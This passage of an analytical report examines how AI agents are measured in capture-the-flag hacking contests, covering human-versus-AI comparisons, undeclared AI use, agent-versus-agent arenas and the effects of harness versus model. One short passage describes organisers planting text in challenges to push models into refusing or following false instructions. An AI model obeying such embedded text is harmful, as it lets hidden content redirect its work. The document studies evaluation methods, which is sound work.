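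The real ratio also stops at 1.69, well above 1.0, so AI may have helped the best teams too. But selection could still explain some of that excess. If the human field in the example had 25 experts and 175 learners, half of its top 5% would be learners, and the ratio for that tier would be 1.5 without any help from AI.

The AI teams also had people working with them, which complicates the comparison because their role is unclear. 0ca calls NeuroGrid an AI-only contest in which agents competed autonomously, while Hack The Box describes the AI teams as working under human oversight. Even BoxPwnr's run, which 0ca calls autonomous, had a phase that he labels "Human-in-the-Loop" and describes as more interactive. The ratios therefore compare people who used agents with people who did not, and the amount of human help probably varied from team to team.

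Some players in the human field may have used AI. Hack The Box's report doesn't explain how the company enforced the human-only rule, and players working from home could easily have asked a chatbot for help. If many did, the comparison understates the benefit of AI.

Prizes may have affected who entered and how hard they tried. CAI's developers describe a $50,000 top prize, while 0ca describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. Either prize would attract people who already run agents, and credits are worth little to anyone else. Hack The Box's report mentions no prizes for either field, so it is unclear whether human teams had a similar reason to keep competing for three days.

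To measure the effect of AI properly, Hack The Box would have had to assign agents at random, for example to half of the registered teams, so that both groups had similar shares of experts and visitors. Even without random assignment, NeuroGrid allows a better comparison than two different contests would. Help Net Security calls it "the cleaner test" compared with the company's 2026 benchmark, in which some teams registered agent accounts alongside their human players.

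### Speed and the best teams

Hack The Box bases its speed figures on the median solve time for each challenge among the teams that solved it, so they share two biases with the Cyber Apocalypse times. Leaving out the teams that gave up makes people look faster, and counting time asleep makes them look slower.

Published accounts of speed also conflict. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved at least one challenge, while Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower on average. According to the press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security may have applied that figure to the whole field.

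In *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a research brief from August 2026, Hack The Box concludes that AI is most valuable when people who already understand the problem direct it. Part of its evidence is that the fastest AI teams were also the highest-ranked. The NeuroGrid results can't establish this conclusion, because nobody measured the operators' expertise. A highly ranked AI team might have had skilled operators, a better model or enough money to run many copies at once.

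The comparison between the best teams, 36 challenges against 32, favours the human side for a different reason. There were eight times as many human teams, and the best of 958 is likely to be stronger than the best of 120 even if the two fields are equally good. Field size also affects the challenges that no agent solved. Three human teams solved the bus ticketing system, for example. At the same success rate, 120 AI teams would produce 0.4 solves on average, and about two times in three they would produce none.

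## Human teams that bring their own AI agents

An AI agent's percentile in a contest shows how it compares with people only if the other teams don't use AI, and by 2026 many teams did. In a hypothetical contest, an agent solves 12 of 20 challenges and 40 of the 100 human teams solve more, so the agent ranks 41st. A year later it faces the same teams on equally hard challenges, but half of the 60 weaker teams now use their own agents and solve 13. The agent is as good as before and again solves 12, but it ranks 71st.

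Teams that use AI also make human solve times less reliable. They finish sooner, which lowers the human time recorded for each challenge and any time horizon calculated from it.

### What organisers could see in 2025

A contest server records when a team opens a challenge, what the team sends to the challenge's server and when it submits a flag, but not what happens on the player's own computer. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that picoCTF's platform does not record the tools that players use offline.

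Undeclared AI use was especially hard to detect in AI vs. Humans, because its challenges needed no live connection to a server and the organisers could see almost none of the work between downloading a challenge and submitting its flag. They knew which entrants had declared themselves to be AI, but they probably had no way to check that the other 150 or so teams were working without it. NeuroGrid's organisers had the same problem with their human-only field.

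CSAW requires a record of the solution for every flag. This rule is practical with 22 teams but much less so with several thousand, and a player who wants to hide their use of a chatbot can leave it out of the record.

### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Organisers can also ask teams to declare their agents. In 2026, teams in Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security staff, had designated accounts for their AI agents. Hack The Box counted 93 such accounts on 54 teams, and 46 of the accounts were active. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points.

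Agent accounts were most common among the leading teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one, as did 16 of the next 75. The other 21 teams with agent accounts finished outside the top 100.

The 4.2% is the share of flags submitted from agent accounts, not the share of the work that AI did. If a player solved a challenge with Claude Code and pasted the flag into the scoring page, it would count as a human submission. Conversely, a person may have helped to find some of the flags that agents submitted. The figure is also an average over the whole contest, including teams without agent accounts, so agents must have submitted a larger share within the 54 teams that had them.

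Hack The Box also compared the contest with its two previous editions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median solve, hours after the contest began | 26.1 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box measured each solve from the start of the event, so the median in the first row is the time by which teams had submitted half of all the flags, not how long a challenge took to solve. The median would be earlier if teams worked faster, but also if the board had more easy challenges or if more teams gave up after the first day.

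The company concedes that it cannot isolate one cause from its data, because so much else changed between the editions. But one of its captions calls the mix of difficulty "comparable", which contradicts a note on the same page.

About 80% of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the growth in complete boards came a year later. A single cause, such as better agents in 2026, would not easily produce both changes.

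Hack The Box also says that the agent accounts on leading teams do not prove that agents made those teams better. Strong teams may adopt new tools first. But the same document makes a causal claim in the heading "AI amplified prepared teams" and calls AI a leading accelerator. The contest results don't support either statement, though both may be true.

*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) does not separate this contest from NeuroGrid. After discussing the agent accounts, it gives NeuroGrid's results, such as the best human team solving 36 challenges and the best AI team 32, without naming a second event. Those results could not have come from the 2026 contest, which had no separate human and AI fields. Help Net Security distinguishes the two events.

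### Signs of undeclared AI use in picoCTF

Undeclared AI use leaves only indirect traces, and the longest record of these comes from picoCTF. Kearns and colleagues studied the teams ranked 6th to 50th each year, a group of committed competitors, and the challenges the organisers rated hard. They also measured the gap in points between first and 50th place.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th |
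|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. AI vs. Humans had the same ceiling effect, but here it affected 50 teams in a ten-day contest. One team finished in under eight hours.

The rest of the field improved too. The average solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%. Nearly half of the active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, up from 20–26% in most earlier years. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes. An evaluator who rated difficulty by the fastest solve, as *Cybench* does, would therefore have given these challenges about an eighth of the human time they would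 have had in 2025, and agents tested on them would have seemed to have much shorter time horizons.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, but they also consider three others. They judge that the challenges were as hard as before, though they are assessing their own organisation's work. Leaked answers usually produce late clusters of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solves came at the opening, from teams at the top of the scoreboard.

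Their case against the remaining explanation, a stronger group of entrants, is weaker. They argue that a more talented field would have improved uniformly, whereas newcomers did better and returning players fell behind. Of the players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest fell after 2023. But a percentile is relative, so an influx of strong newcomers would also push returning players down. The speed of the solves is better evidence, since even a stronger group of students seems unlikely to read and solve a typical hard challenge in five minutes without automation.

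Some agents were also identifiable from the platform's logs, which recorded automated scans and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Several participants wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found web pages presenting invented flags as real and had submitted them without checking. They also asked the organisers to get the pages taken down. This evidence covers only a small number of participants, and Kearns and colleagues call it preliminary.

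The table suggests that the 2025 placements are fairly reliable. Some of the teams Claude competed against in picoCTF that March surely used chatbots, but the top results were still within the range of earlier years. The human teams in AI vs. Humans, held the same month, were probably a usable comparison group too, although a chatbot could have helped more with its easier challenges. No similar evidence supports a percentile from an open contest in 2026.

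### Has AI broken the open format?

Players had reached a similar conclusion before the picoCTF data came out. The challenges lead for the 2026 contest of RITSEC, a student security club, recalls that most of the community thought it impossible to place well in the team DiceGang's qualifier a few weeks earlier without letting language models solve at least some challenges (sylvie.fyi, 2026).

The best-known version of the argument that frontier AI has "broken the open CTF format" is kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (1 May 2026). It was written by an Australian player who competed until the end of 2025 with TheHackersCrew, an international team that regularly placed in the top ten of major contests.

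The kabir.au essay accepts that players have always used tools, but objects to a model doing the reasoning and leaving the player to copy the flag. After GPT-4, many medium challenges could be solved with a single prompt, but most hard ones could not. That changed in late 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. A team could write a short program that read the list of challenges from the contest's website and started a copy of Claude on each, then begin work an hour later on whatever was left. The essay argues that with GPT-5.5, a team that pays for enough attempts can often solve even very hard challenges within 48 hours, so contests have become "pay-to-win".

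If the essay is right, an open scoreboard now measures a mixture of skill, automation and spending. The essay draws on experience and gives no data, but the picoCTF results and the 16 nearly complete boards that Include Security counted at BSidesSF in 2026 are consistent with its argument for easy and medium contests. Its claim about spending is harder to check because teams rarely publish what they paid.

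Defenders of the format say AI still struggles with the hardest contests, such as the DEF CON final. kabir.au agrees, but says players reach those finals through easier qualifiers. If agents determine who qualifies, fewer of the people who could solve the harder challenges will reach the finals.

Another reply compares language models with chess engines, which did not kill chess. The essay answers that tournament players may not consult an engine during a game. *The Death of the CTF* (Security Boulevard, March 2026), an earlier form of the argument, also draws on chess. It proposes that players voluntarily log their use of AI while assisted and unassisted play can still be told apart. That may no longer be possible in large online contests, since Kearns and colleagues write that they cannot reliably distinguish participants who understand a solution from those who can only obtain one.

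A retelling of the essay adds that participation in public contests fell by 70% between 2023 and 2026, but the essay gives no participation figure. It says that player activity "felt lower" and that several strong teams have stopped playing or play with fewer people. It also says that PlaidCTF no longer runs, which would explain why no agent has a published rank there for 2026.

The available counts from picoCTF neither confirm nor rule out a fall of that size. Anthropic counted 10,460 teams in 2025, and Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 in 2026, 72% fewer. But the 2026 teams averaged 4.8 members, about twice as many as in Cyber Apocalypse, so the two counts may not measure the same thing. The number of individual participants fell from 39,349 in 2019 to 14,286 in 2026, but those two figures don't show when people left or whether AI was the reason.

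### How organisers are changing the rules

kabir.au considers a ban on AI almost impossible to enforce in an open online event, and thinks technical defences fail too. Organisers have planted text meant to make a model refuse the task or follow false instructions, but newer models mostly ignore it. They have built challenges on software released after a model's training, but agents can search the web. Puzzles designed to confuse agents tend to be unpleasant for people as well.

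Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, accepts most of this diagnosis but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He works for the security company OtterSec, which has committed $100,000 to contests that try new formats. He blames Jeopardy scoring, in which each challenge is either solved or not and the total score is capped. Once AI brings many teams close to the maximum, luck and the number of tokens each team can afford decide much of the remaining difference between them.

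KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have made rare flags worth far more than common ones. Suppose agents solve 20 routine challenges for one team, while another team solves nine of them and one very hard challenge that nobody else can. If common flags are worth 50 points and the rare one 500, the first team wins by 1,000 to 950. If common flags are worth 10 points and the rare one 1,000, the second team wins by 1,090 to 200. The method works only while there are challenges that AI cannot solve, and Debono doubts that it can last.

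He also suggests live rounds without AI, in which players share their screens, and more on-site contests, where organisers can watch the players. Kearns and colleagues also expect meaningful comparison between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, and the global contest to become mainly a place to learn. Those settings would restore a human comparison group, but it would be small and selected.

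Other organisers have made the agent part of the task. In March 2026, iCTF, a contest for vetted school and undergraduate teams, included its first challenges that required entrants to build and upload an AI agent. *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), from ACTION, the research institute that helps run the contest, attributes the change to how security work is developing.

Debono's own experiment replaced the flag with a tournament. Teams had to work out how a first-person shooter communicated with its server, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams' players. He thinks the ranking reflected effort well, but doesn't know how to apply the idea to web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges.

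People often propose attack-defence contests, which already score teams against each other, as the replacement. Debono has reservations about these too, because a competitive team needs several people and preparation can matter more than finding flaws. For example, automated tools for copying other teams' attacks help a great deal, and AI makes them easier to build.

### Matching agents against agents

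Evaluators mainly interested in AI can also drop the human competitors and let agents attack each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders because the usual contests may be close to saturation, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), from Alias Robotics, makes a similar case. Alias Robotics researchers had already run agents in 23 attack-defence contests for *Cybersecurity AI* in 2025. In their *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in attack-defence play.

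The largest study of this kind so far is CyberArena, by researchers from 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions. The researchers matched 12 combinations of model and harness in 466 valid games. 机器之心 (Machine Heart) described the study in November 2026 in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*.

Each game has two agents and three rounds of 20 minutes. Both agents run the same vulnerable service, and each tries to steal the other's flags while protecting its own. New flags appear every round and the old ones expire, but repairs stay in place, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second. An agent may rewrite its service's code or restart the service. If it blocks all traffic or breaks a normal function, automatic checks detect this and the agent loses points. The score gives equal weight to capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping the service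 working.

Of the 40 challenges, 14 were adapted from attack-defence contests, including the DEF CON final, and 26 were built from publicly known flaws in open-source software. For each challenge, the researchers prepared a flawed and a repaired version and checked that the attack worked only on the flawed one. AI reviewers examined the challenges, and people made the final check.

The researchers estimated each agent's ability in attack, defence and keeping its service available, adjusting for challenge difficulty and other conditions. They did this because not every agent can play every other many times, so a simple win rate would favour agents with easier matches. After each batch of games, they refitted the estimates and chose the next pairings to be as informative as possible.

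They checked the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, an older method that gives each player a single strength. If two players have strengths a and b, then:

`probability that the first beats the second = a / (a + b)`

A player with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times in four. The computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. The two rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.85, which means they disagree on the order of about five of the 66 pairs among the 12 entrants.

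The top two are one of those pairs. The main method puts GPT-5.6 Sol first with 78.6 points and Claude Opus 5 second with 73.8, while Bradley–Terry reverses them. Claude won three of their eight direct games, lost two and drew three. The difference is not statistically significant, so the study has no clear winner. Both were well ahead of the rest, with win rates of 0.83 and 0.86, while no other entrant exceeded 0.59. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came third with 68.5.

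Fast repairs helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Its median time to a first repair was 2.3 minutes, while the others' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one game it captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 42 seconds and repaired its own service half a minute later. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants of it, but bundled the three repairs and installed them only after almost 19 minutes.

The researchers also gave the 40 challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 as ordinary puzzles, with nobody defending and two attempts each. All three models solved 30 of them. On those 30 challenges in the games, their capture rates in the third round were 52%, 37% and 35%.

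Machine Heart takes this to mean that static scores hide real differences between models, and the result supports that. The three models tied on the 30 puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol pulled ahead in the games, while Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 remained about level. The result is weaker evidence that static scores overstate what the models can do. In the games, an agent had to attack and defend at once in 20-minute rounds, and the third round is the hardest for an attacker because the defender has had two rounds to make repairs. A capture rate also depends on the opponent, so the puzzle score might be a better guide to performance against the poorly maintained systems that many organisations run.

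Relative scores like this can't hit a ceiling the way scores on a fixed set of challenges can, because a stronger entrant wins more. But the rating describes an agent's standing among these 12 entrants, and no human team has played in the arena, so it can't be converted into a human percentile.

The study also rates each model together with its harness. The top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ran in their own developers' coding agents, while GLM-5.3 ran in the open-source tool OpenCode. The average cost per game was $4.70 for GLM-5.3, $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $30.60 for Claude Opus 5. The study comes closest to isolating the model's effect when it compares two versions in the same harness. Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI.

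## What a placement measures: model, harness, effort and operator

CyberArena's ratings and the ranks in every 2025 contest describe a model together with its harness. A contest rank also reflects the hours spent building the agent, the money and time its operator gave it, and anything the operator did while it ran. To rank developers' models from a scoreboard, an analyst would have to separate the model's contribution from all of these, and the published accounts rarely contain enough information to do so.

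### The agents in AI vs. Humans

Petrov and Volkov describe the designs of four of the seven agents in their results. The table also includes what Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Turtayev and colleagues, and Anthropic report about their own agents.

| Agent | Solved | Model | Harness | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | Not stated for this contest | The developers' own framework | About 500 hours |
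| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | Claude | Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt about CTFs | Not stated |
| FCT | 19 | Probably Claude | Tools to read challenge files and submit flags | Not stated |
| imperturbable | 19 | Claude, at least in part | Claude Code and a modified EnIGMA, a research harness | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
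| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | Palisade's 2024 harness | About five weeks |

The FCT row is inferred from the match between that entry's result and the one Anthropic reports for Claude. CAI's model is also uncertain. Its developers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their week of practice on Hack The Box, but they do not say which model they entered in the contest. If they used the same one, all four agents with 19 solves ran at least partly on Claude, and their order, from 20th to 33rd, would give no evidence of how one developer's model compares with another's.

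React&Plan, the only agent in the table that certainly used OpenAI's models, solved 14 challenges. This doesn't show that Claude is better than GPT, because React&Plan combined models from 2024 with a harness that Palisade had built for high-school-level challenges, and no known entrant ran Claude in that harness or GPT-4o in Claude Code.

Building time doesn't explain the scores either. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, imperturbable's builder spent 17, and Palisade added a prompt to an off-the-shelf agent. All three agents solved 19 challenges, and the off-the-shelf one came second among the AI entrants in Palisade's results. If 17 hours were enough to reach the ceiling, CAI's extra hours could not improve its score. They may have helped a week later in Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI did far better than the Claude Code agent.

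Elaborate harnesses may also help less as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a simple reference harness for automated penetration testing, reports that researchers in the field gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones and more capable models. If models keep doing more of what the harness used to do, the benefit of building one is temporary.

People contributed to the scores in ways the scoreboard doesn't record. Imperturbable's builder wrote separate prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering and kept adjusting them. The prompts gave the model advice that an experienced player might give a beginner: to inspect the task carefully before choosing a strategy, not to guess the flag from what it ought to mean, and to use particular tools that language models handle well.

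CAI's operators could also intervene during a run by pressing Ctrl+C. Its developers report that human intervention at strategic points raised success rates and saved time in their tests, particularly on complex cryptography and reverse engineering challenges. AI vs. Humans had only those two categories. The developers describe the supervision there as minimal, so the help may have been slight, but these were the categories where they had found human help most useful.

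In Palisade's laboratory tests, changing how the harness read commands lowered the score nearly as much as switching to a much smaller model. Turtayev and colleagues found that React&Plan solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks with GPT-4o and 71 with GPT-4o mini. When they kept GPT-4o but went back to the old way of reading commands from the model's output, it solved 73.

The old harness also ranked OpenAI's GPT-4 above the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in one attempt and GPT-4o solved 26, and after ten attempts the totals were 53 and 43. An evaluator relying on that harness would have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking. GPT-4o did far better in the new harness, but a fair comparison would need GPT-4's score there too.

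### One entry with four developers' models

The clearest record of how an entry can mix models comes from NeuroGrid, where 0ca's agent BoxPwnr came fifth. 0ca published a log of which model solved which challenge. The column of open challenges in the table below follows the order of the log. The log leaves out one of the 36 challenges, which the table counts as open throughout.

| Phase | Model | Harness | Challenges still open | Solved |
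|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast | BoxPwnr | 36 | 8 |
| 2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BoxPwnr | 28, shared with Claude | 6 |
| 2 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BoxPwnr | 28, shared with Gemini | 4 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant | 18 | 5 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 13 | 3, one of them partly |
| 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex | Codex | 10 | 4 |

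The models can't be ranked by number of solves or by share of open challenges solved, because each one started with whatever the earlier ones had left. Claude solved 12 challenges, Grok 8, Gemini 6 and GPT 4, but GPT solved 40% of the challenges open to it and Grok only 22%. Five of Grok's eight solves were on challenges rated Very Easy or Easy, while all four of GPT's were on Medium or Hard challenges that were still open on the last day.

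According to the log, Gemini and Claude together solved ten challenges that Grok had left unsolved in the same harness, six of them rated Very Easy. Gemini and Claude were probably stronger than the free Grok model, although a second Grok run would also have solved some of the ten.

The effect of changing the harness is harder to determine for Claude. Sonnet 4.5 solved four challenges in BoxPwnr, then five more in Cursor and three more in Claude Code. 0ca credits Claude Code's "superior harness" for the last three. But each change of harness also gave the model another attempt, and the move to Cursor also brought more human help.

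0ca used Cursor for five of the 30 solves in his log, in the phase he labels "Human-in-the-Loop", although he claims no manual intervention. He links to the recorded sessions for four of the five, so readers can check how much he steered the model. He stopped using Cursor because it became expensive.

His fifth place also partly reflects his caution about money. He ran six machines in parallel for 36 challenges. He expected language models to fail on Hard challenges, based on his experience with Hack The Box's practice machines, so he was slow to pay for the best models. On the last day he tried Codex for the first time, and it solved two Hard challenges. If he entered again, he would run one copy per challenge and start BoxPwnr, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI side by side.

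CAI, which won NeuroGrid's AI division, switches between models automatically. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, it runs mainly on alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, and hands over to another model for a few steps when alias1 seems unsure. It estimates uncertainty from the probabilities alias1 assigned to the words it wrote and from its stated confidence in the task. The switch happens when the combined measure rises above a threshold, according to the paper's text, but when it falls below one, according to a figure caption. The paper's cost example pairs alias1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so a win for CAI can't be credited to alias1 alone. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also combined models from several developers.

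### What 20 challenges can establish

Even if the entries had differed only in their models, AI vs. Humans had too few challenges to rank them. A score of 19 out of 20 is only an estimate of the agent's true success rate, which is the share it would solve of a very large number of similar challenges. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed score reasonably well.

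| Solved | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |

A true rate of 80% would fit all three scores. This comparison is rather crude because it ignores that the agents faced the same challenges. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the challenges that one agent solved and the other missed.

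For CAI and React&Plan, the published totals are enough to do this. No AI entrant solved the last challenge, so all 14 that React&Plan solved must be among CAI's 19. The two agents differ on exactly five challenges, and CAI solved all five. If the agents were equally good, each of the five would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss:

`p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625`

The factor of two accounts for the equal chance that React&Plan would have won all five. The result is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six differences in the same direction would give 0.031, so an agent would have had to solve 13 challenges or fewer to differ significantly from one that solved 19. The lowest score was 14, so none of the 21 pairs of Palisade's seven agents differs significantly.

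CAI was still probably better than React&Plan. It also solved ten times as many challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, and a p-value of 0.0625 is some evidence of a difference. But the test compares whole entries, so even a significant result would not have shown that one model was better than another. It also assumes that the five challenges are independent, so the evidence is weaker if two of them relied on the same trick.

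Detecting smaller differences takes far more challenges. Suppose that, of all challenges, agent A solves 10% that agent B misses, and B solves 5% that A misses, so A's success rate is five points higher. An evaluator would need about 470 challenges for an 80% chance of a significant result. The largest board in the 2025 contests described so far had 62 challenges.

Each agent also ran only once. Repeated runs usually end the same way, but Turtayev and colleagues saw agents solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next with identical settings. A second run could easily have changed the order of the tied agents, which depended on finishing times.

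### The case for elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov did not set out to rank models. They wanted to know how much anyone could get out of current AI systems, and for that purpose different harnesses are an advantage. They propose elicitation bounties, which are prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a task. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evaluations by a single team have repeatedly underestimated what models can do.
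2. Much of the shortfall came from the harness and the effort behind it, and a team can't be sure that its own approach is the best one.
3. Several independent teams will try more approaches than one team would, and the evaluator can use the best result.
4. A modest prize in an existing contest attracts such teams quickly and cheaply.

The evidence for underestimation is good. Besides the results of Project Naptime and InterCode-CTF, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Petrov and Volkov acknowledge that some later, higher scores may be due to luck.

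The benefit of using a variety of harnesses is less certain. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tests it on 33 challenges from *Cybench*, with Alias Robotics' model alias2-mini in four harnesses. The best harness solved 15 challenges, and the four solved 17 between them. When agents in different harnesses shared their findings during the run, they solved 19.

These gains are small, and each harness ran only once. Four runs of the best harness might also have solved 17, because repetition alone can help a lot, as it did for GPT-4o in Palisade's old harness. The improvement from 15 to 19 is not statistically significant on the paired test, since four differences, all in one direction, give a p-value of 0.125.

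The argument is weaker still because most of the teams that Palisade invited did not enter. The best result in a contest is a useful estimate of what AI can do only if some of the best builders take part.

The contest was also cheap mainly because other people had already paid for the work. CAI's 500 hours earned $750, or $1.50 an hour. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues value an hour of human work at $48.54 when they compare CAI's costs with those of human experts. At that rate, 500 hours would cost about $24,000, more than three times the prize pool. Alias Robotics was building CAI anyway, so the bounty did not have to cover that cost. A bounty for a skill that no company was already working on might need a much larger prize.

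Publicity was part of the reward for entrants. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) cites first places in contests as validation of CAI's "expert-level performance". It also describes CAI as working without human intervention, although CAI's developers had reported some supervision in AI vs. Humans. Entrants who want publicity have a reason to choose contests they expect to do well in and to play down human help. Organisers could reduce the problem by paying only for entries with complete logs, as CSAW does for its AI-assisted contest.

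Logs would also make the results more useful to evaluators. Palisade learned that an agent could solve 19 of the challenges, but it published no design for FCT, Cyagent or Project S1ngularity. To correct its own tests, a developer would need to know which part of the harness accounted for the result.

The most important limit of a bounty is that it can't show what AI is unable to do. Each captured flag proves that some combination of model and harness could find it, but a challenge that no agent solves proves much less. If each of Palisade's seven agents had an independent 10% chance of solving the last challenge in AI vs. Humans, all seven would still fail 48% of the time. At 95% confidence, seven failures only rule out a success rate above about 35% per agent, and the evidence is weaker still because the agents shared models.

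A bounty gives a lower limit on a model's abilities, and that limit rises as more people try. An evaluator who must decide whether the model is safe to release would like an upper limit, but a bounty still improves on a single team's result. Petrov and Volkov present bounties as a complement to in-house testing.

### A design that could rank models

To rank models, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. The standard method is a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness, on the same challenges, with equal budgets and several repetitions. The invented scores below show how a contest can put models in the wrong order.

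| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% |

Model B scores ten percentage points higher than model A in both harnesses. But if A's developer enters it in harness X and B's developer uses harness Y, A leads the scoreboard 70% to 60%.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, sets out how to separate the influences. Each score is a sum of parts:

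`score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation`

The overall mean here is 65%. A model's effect is its average minus the overall mean, which is −5 points for A and +5 for B. Harness X has an effect of +10 and Y of −10. Because each model is paired with each harness equally often, the squared effects add up to the total variation. The model contributes 4 × 5² = 100 and the harness 4 × 10² = 400, so the harness accounts for 80% of the variation.

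The interaction is what remains in a cell after subtracting the other effects, and it measures how well a particular model suits a particular harness. It is zero in this example. If B scored only 60% in harness X, A would win there and B would still win in Y. Their averages would be equal, and which model was better would depend on the harness.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that when a harness appears in only one benchmark, its general effect can't be told apart from its fit with that benchmark. Likewise, when a harness runs with only one model, its general effect can't be told apart from its fit with that model, however many challenges are added. In AI vs. Humans, Claude appeared in at least two harnesses, but no harness is known to have run models from two developers.

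#### One harness for every model

The simplest control is to run all the models in the same harness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with seven models on 23 challenges, giving each model a system prompt, a Linux command line and up to 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 challenges, o3-mini solved 14, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13 each, GPT-4o solved 11, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 solved 10 and 8. These results are better evidence about the models than any 2025 scoreboard, although the researchers picked the challenges themselves and ran each model only once per challenge.

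Comparing models in a single harness may still favour one of them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Ranking models only in the standard harness would understate the performance of those that work best in their developer's own. To address this, *When Agents Fail* (2026) tests a few models in their developers' harnesses, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, alongside the crossed comparison.

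#### What crossed studies have found

Most studies that separate the effects of model and harness use programming or general office tasks, and in several of them the model matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which five harnesses with the same model differed by up to 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8. Twelve scores would usually spread more widely than five, but probably not three times as widely.

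*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model and harness shares are small because they describe single attempts, which mostly depend on the task and on chance. If two models solved 60% and 40% of the same tasks, the choice of model would explain only 4% of the variation. By the same arithmetic, if about half of all attempts succeeded, the models' success rates typically differed from their average by about eight percentage points, and the harnesses' by less than three.

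*Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in three harnesses, in which the harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points, and a study of 66 combinations, in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study of 33 harnesses in which scores shifted while the order of the models stayed stable. These findings are compatible if changing the harness reorders models with similar scores but not models that are far apart. In that case, the harness could affect the order of the leading models, whose scores are usually close.

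It is also unclear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one of its two scores, better models tended to vary less between harnesses (correlation −0.73), but on the other there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

The harness probably mattered more in the contests of 2025 than it does in these studies. The studies mostly compare finished, general-purpose products, all of which can at least open a file and run a command. In Cyber Apocalypse, three of the four agents had a harness that was not designed for remote machines, and no model could have made up for that.

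#### Equal budgets and repeated runs

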